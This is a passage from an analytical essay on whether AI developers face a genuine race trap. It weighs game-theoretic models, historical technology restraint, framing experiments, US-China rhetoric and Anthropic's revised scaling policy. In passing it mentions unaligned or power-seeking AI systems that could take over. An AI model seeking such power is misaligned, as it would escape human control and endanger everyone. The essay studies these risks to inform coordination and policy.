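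Her spreadsheet allows for a rival with worse values, which can outweigh the benefits of caution. In the simplified calculation above, putting everything into safety beats putting everything into speed as long as the chance that the rival would waste a safe AI is below 14 per cent, which is also the chance that an unaligned AI goes wrong. So the reply is strong for someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and the rival is very bad, but it weakens as AI looks more dangerous.

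Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher concerned about both China and safety, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead and then use part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government actually uses the time for safety. Neither is certain, and a lead does not improve safety if the leader is afraid to use it.

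The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah opposed slowing down because delay might make later progress more abrupt. If developers pause while chips and algorithms keep improving, whoever resumes can jump ahead, and an unaligned system could take over more easily. He also expected restrictions to fall mainly on companies that take safety seriously, while others avoided them by denying that they were building such powerful systems.

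Grace had considered similar arguments for speed and thought they could go either way. Shah's first objection applies most clearly to a pause in training that doesn't limit chip production. Limits on chips would shrink the jump, though stopping people from finding better algorithms is much harder. Delay also helps with work that faster AI cannot do by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a political agreement that would keep the loser of a race from starting a war.

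### Disagreement instead of a trap

Some critics think that AI developers are not caught in a trap. The people who run AI companies would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and would share in the longer lives and greater wealth they hope AI will bring. These critics argue that developers press on because they expect large benefits and consider the risk acceptable. Competition may speed them up a little, but they would build the technology without it. If this is right, the dispute is an ordinary disagreement about facts and values.

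The critics reasoned that developers who felt trapped would lobby for rules that slowed everyone down, and they knew of no such lobbying. But on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated means of pausing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to the newspaper Dawn, the company argued that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would only change who was in front. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

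Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Gulf News reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed (*Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*).

Developers caught in the trap would probably make appeals like these, although a company risks little by endorsing a slowdown that may never happen. But Amodei also writes that he became convinced only over the previous few months, partly because AI had begun to advance much faster that summer. His earlier conduct was therefore partly due to a different judgement of the risk, as the critics suppose. Both explanations can be true. A developer may expect such large benefits that it would reject a permanent ban, and still want a year or two of testing before it releases its most powerful system. Competition could leave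 it too little time for that testing, even though it would have built the system if it had no rivals.

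## Whether belief in the trap feeds the race and excuses it

Belief in the trap could help cause the race. People who think nobody can stop AI developers may not try, and a developer that thinks nobody can stop its rivals may speed up. The belief could also give a developer a respectable excuse for what it already wanted to do. The charge of fatalism is easier to test than the charge of excuse-making, because history shows whether people can hold back a valuable technology.

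### Technologies that people held back

In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Grace denies that technology follows an inevitable path. She lists valuable technologies that people appear to have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research.

One of her examples is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some of these experiments. The following year, at the Asilomar conference, they agreed on precautions, and most of the work resumed. This closely parallels an AI pause because the researchers themselves asked for time to write safety rules. But there were few of them, many relied on public money, and no company had spent billions trying to finish first. The halt was also short, so it shows that researchers can pause part of a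 field but not that they can close it for good.

Human cloning and the genetic alteration of humans have stayed rare for much longer. Grace says that countries barely pursue them, even though they might make a country more competitive and there is no explicit agreement to hold back. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of embryos that became babies, China imprisoned him, which counts against the assumption that China will do whatever the West gives up. But the temptation is weaker than with AI, because a government that bred cleverer citizens would wait about twenty years for them to start work, while a new AI model can earn money within weeks.

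Grace's most striking medical example is the strep A vaccine. She says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban followed a small trial in which three vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, the disease the vaccine was meant to prevent. One cautious regulator held back a very useful product for decades. But most of the deaths were in poor countries, where people could pay little for a vaccine, so the commercial pressure to develop one was much weaker than the death toll suggests.

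These cases refute the claim that a valuable technology always goes ahead at full speed. But none of them involved as much money as AI, or a prize that rival governments thought might decide which of them was stronger. Nuclear weapons did offer such a prize, yet most states have never built them, and Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's impressive feats of coordination. However, that restraint came after several states had raced to get the bomb, and it relies on inspectors and a treaty.

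Grace also suspects people who worry about AI of treating any pressure above zero as irresistible, so that they count a delay as no delay if it can't last forever and call a regulation worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. She admits this may be unfair to them. But even on Alexander's lake the pressure is limited. A farmer gains $299 a month by switching off his filter, so a monthly fine of $600 that reached only half the offenders would be enough to stop him. AI companies hope to gain far more, and governments may never impose penalties large enough to deter them. Still, the difficulty depends on the sizes of the gain and the penalty, which can both change.

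### Coordination without a treaty

Grace gives everyday examples of people coordinating without a worldwide agreement. People who think coordination is hopeless often have such an agreement in mind, one that every party has a reason to break. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would benefit from it and everyone knows this. Few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them beautiful, because it would look strange. Some rules about acceptable speech survive because people fear punishment for failing to condemn those who break them. Alexander's imaginary country keeps its electric shocks in the same way, so this mechanism can sustain good rules as well as bad ones.

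If advanced AI is as dangerous to its builders as Grace fears, spreading good information might be enough to deter most of them. If it is less dangerous, disapproval could still lead engineers to turn down jobs and investors to put their money elsewhere. Governments with similar interests might also pass similar laws without negotiating. It seems to Grace that countries with quite different cultures have become cautious in similar ways about many of the technologies on her list.

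The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that any of this would work. He expected regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases, and he thought the attempt would turn AI researchers against people who worry about safety. Grace's list answers his first point well, since vaccines cure diseases too. She replies to the second that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that the median researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent.

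A more serious problem is that informal norms don't stop everyone. Someone who eats sand harms nobody else, but one developer who ignores the disapproval could cause a disaster. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. Norms could therefore reduce how many developers race and how much funding they get, but are unlikely to stop the last few developers without inspection and enforcement.

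### How pessimism can fulfil itself

In Grace's game with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, holding back makes sense only for a player who is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back too. A player who is 85 per cent sure holds back, because doing so has an expected payoff of −1.5, compared with −1.75 for building. Suppose this player then reads several articles about how rivals never stop, and becomes only 75 per cent sure. Holding back now has an expected payoff of −2.5 and building has one of −2.25, so the player builds. If the other player expects this and builds too, each has an expected payoff of −6 instead of 0, although neither the danger nor the prize has changed.

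More generally, if the chance of disaster is *p*, between 45 and 90 per cent, a player should hold back when the chance that the other will do so is at least

0.9 / *p* − 1.

At a 60 per cent risk of disaster, the player needs to be only 50 per cent sure of the other player, and at a 75 per cent risk, only 20 per cent sure. Convincing both sides of the danger can therefore make up for a lack of trust between them. Below a 45 per cent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and pessimism about the other player makes no difference. The charge that fatalism feeds the race therefore depends on how strong Grace's case is that AI is a coordination game.

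Experiments have tested whether describing a game differently changes how people play it. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had 48 people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money, calling it the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others. The cooperation rate was 34.6 percentage points higher under the "Community" name. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists this study with ten others. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) repeated the comparison with 448 people and a single round, and found a difference of 18.5 points. Several of the other experiments found no clear effect, and in one with 52 people, cooperation was 8.9 points lower under the "Community" name than under "Banker".

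The paper also reports an experiment with 188 people. Over ten rounds, participants gave more to a common fund in the "Community" version than in the "Wall Street" version, but in a single round the names made no reliable difference. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) instead reports higher contributions under the "Wall Street" name, but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for players' beliefs about one another.

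A game's name therefore seems to work by changing what players expect of others, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Ellingsen and colleagues found that the name had an effect when both players chose at the same time but not when they chose in turn. This suggests that calling AI a race is most harmful where rivals can't see what the others are doing, as with secret projects. None of the eleven studies used the word "race", and their players had much less at stake than an AI company, so the studies make the danger plausible but don't show how large it is.

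### Fear of China

If American officials expect China to race, they may relax their own rules to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a national security strategy. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects the three assumptions it depends on: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that being ahead makes a country safer.

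He answers the first by saying that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This wouldn't persuade someone who expects a decisive breakthrough, because then even a short lead could matter. He answers the second by claiming that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, which overstates their role. He also cites better evidence, a review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

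His reply to the third assumption is the strongest. Some safety rules protect the country that adopts them whatever its rivals do. Requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder for a terrorist in that country to build a biological weapon with an AI model's help. A country that drops such a rule to keep up with China gives up some of its own security, so it isn't in the position of Alexander's fish farmers.

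Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, but fear that it may feel compelled to if the American account of a race takes hold. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that this account is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

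Rendall and colleagues themselves cite some evidence on the other side, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A month earlier Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Wu was not setting government policy, but Chinese companies could become serious competitors without a state plan to win. Rendall and colleagues also rely on what China says and does in public, which would reveal little about a secret programme. Their conclusion is reasonable about the present but offers limited reassurance about the next few years.

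### Citing rivals to justify speed

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) answers the objection that AI companies are obviously in a race by arguing that people can race even when racing doesn't serve them. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also describes cities that drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities do this isn't a good enough reason to join in.

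The distinction matters because people use the race to justify both moving fast despite great harm to others and giving up on coordination because rivals will supposedly never stop. Grace says that both justifications require the incentives to be those of a race, and that it isn't enough that people are racing. Even real incentives would not fully justify harming others, just as a fish farmer's gain from polluting explains why he does it but doesn't give him a right to.

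Companies and politicians have often cited rivals in this way. In advice to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to Abiri, the ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the argument does not always persuade lawmakers.

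Anthropic's case is harder to judge, because the company weakened its own promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary plan for limiting catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version, from 2023, to pausing if it couldn't have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

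Anthropic (2026) described the change as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on risk reports, external review and industry-wide recommendations, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps them. These may be useful, but risk reports are a weaker safeguard than a promise to stop.

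The change is good evidence that competition weakened a safeguard, which is what believers in the trap would predict. It is less clear that Anthropic had no choice. The company already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. The executive's objection also applies only to commitments a company makes alone. It does not rule out a conditional promise, such as pausing whenever the main rivals do, and both 2026 versions have an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

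### The Gardener as a reason to be first

Belief in the trap can also give developers a more idealistic reason to move fast. If only Alexander's Gardener can end destructive competition, a developer that trusts its own values has a reason to build superintelligence before anyone else. Two developers that reason this way will race each other, even though both want to end such competition. Alexander does not draw this conclusion in the essay. He says he wants humans, or something that respects them, to be in charge, and not himself in particular.

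The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the tension in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Alexander admits that with perfect central coordination "you risk Stalin", and that without any central authority people stay stuck in traps. He calls this a really hard problem but ends by choosing the Gardener, and Carlsmith concludes that Alexander is prepared to run a substantial risk of Stalin. Carlsmith sees a similar willingness in Yudkowsky, who thinks somebody must use AI to stop everyone else from building a system that destroys the world. Yudkowsky mentions burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, as a rough measure of the power this would take, though he says he doesn't advocate it. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do.

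He also notices that in a simple version of the argument about AI risk, a power-seeking AI is objectionable only because it has the wrong values, so a human group that wants the same power for good ends escapes the criticism. Most people are more suspicious of anyone who seeks unlimited power. History gives them good reason to be, which is partly why political traditions require checks and balances. Every racer can claim that it would use the power well, so the claim doesn't show which of them should win.

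Carlsmith accepts that some threats might require a frightening amount of central control. But he thinks Alexander's case depends on unsettled questions, such as how badly good values do in competition and how well minds cleverer than ours would coordinate. If the answers are favourable, the Gardener isn't the only way out, and the need to be first largely disappears.

### Telling a constraint from an excuse

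People can explain why developers race without approving of it, and many who describe the trap want to end it. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to argue for regulation and international agreements, and some of the loudest calls for a coordinated slowdown in 2026 came from inside AI companies. The pressure to race can also be real. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. In Roussel and colleagues' model, rivals who are nearly level and fear defeat more than disaster will race regardless of what they promise. Even Grace concedes that holding back may be pointless if a rival has misjudged the game and is racing anyway.

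An actor that is trapped should want a limit that binds everyone. A farmer who says he can't afford to run a filter alone should welcome a rule that makes all thousand farmers run one, because his income would rise from nothing to $700 a month. If he fights the rule, he has another reason for polluting. By this standard, Anthropic's call in June 2026 for a coordinated way to pause counts in its favour. The proposed ban on state laws fits poorly with a claim to be trapped, since it would have freed American developers from rules without requiring anything of China in return.

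The test has weaknesses. A company can say it supports a limit without meaning it, so it gives stronger evidence if it accepts inspectors in its data centres, lobbies for a binding law or publishes the conditions under which it would stop. A leader might also support a pause because it would keep its rivals behind, so support from a company that is already behind is more convincing. And an actor may oppose a limit because it sincerely doubts that anyone could enforce it, but it should then be able to say what kind of inspection would satisfy it.

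Some precautions put a racer at so little disadvantage that competition is a poor excuse for neglecting them. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries have the same reason to share ways of controlling AI, since none of them gains if a rival loses control of its system. Governments can also propose a mutual slowdown. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, China could propose one and expect the United States to accept. The same is true in reverse, so a government that blames its rival for the lack of rules should be able to say what it has offered that rival.
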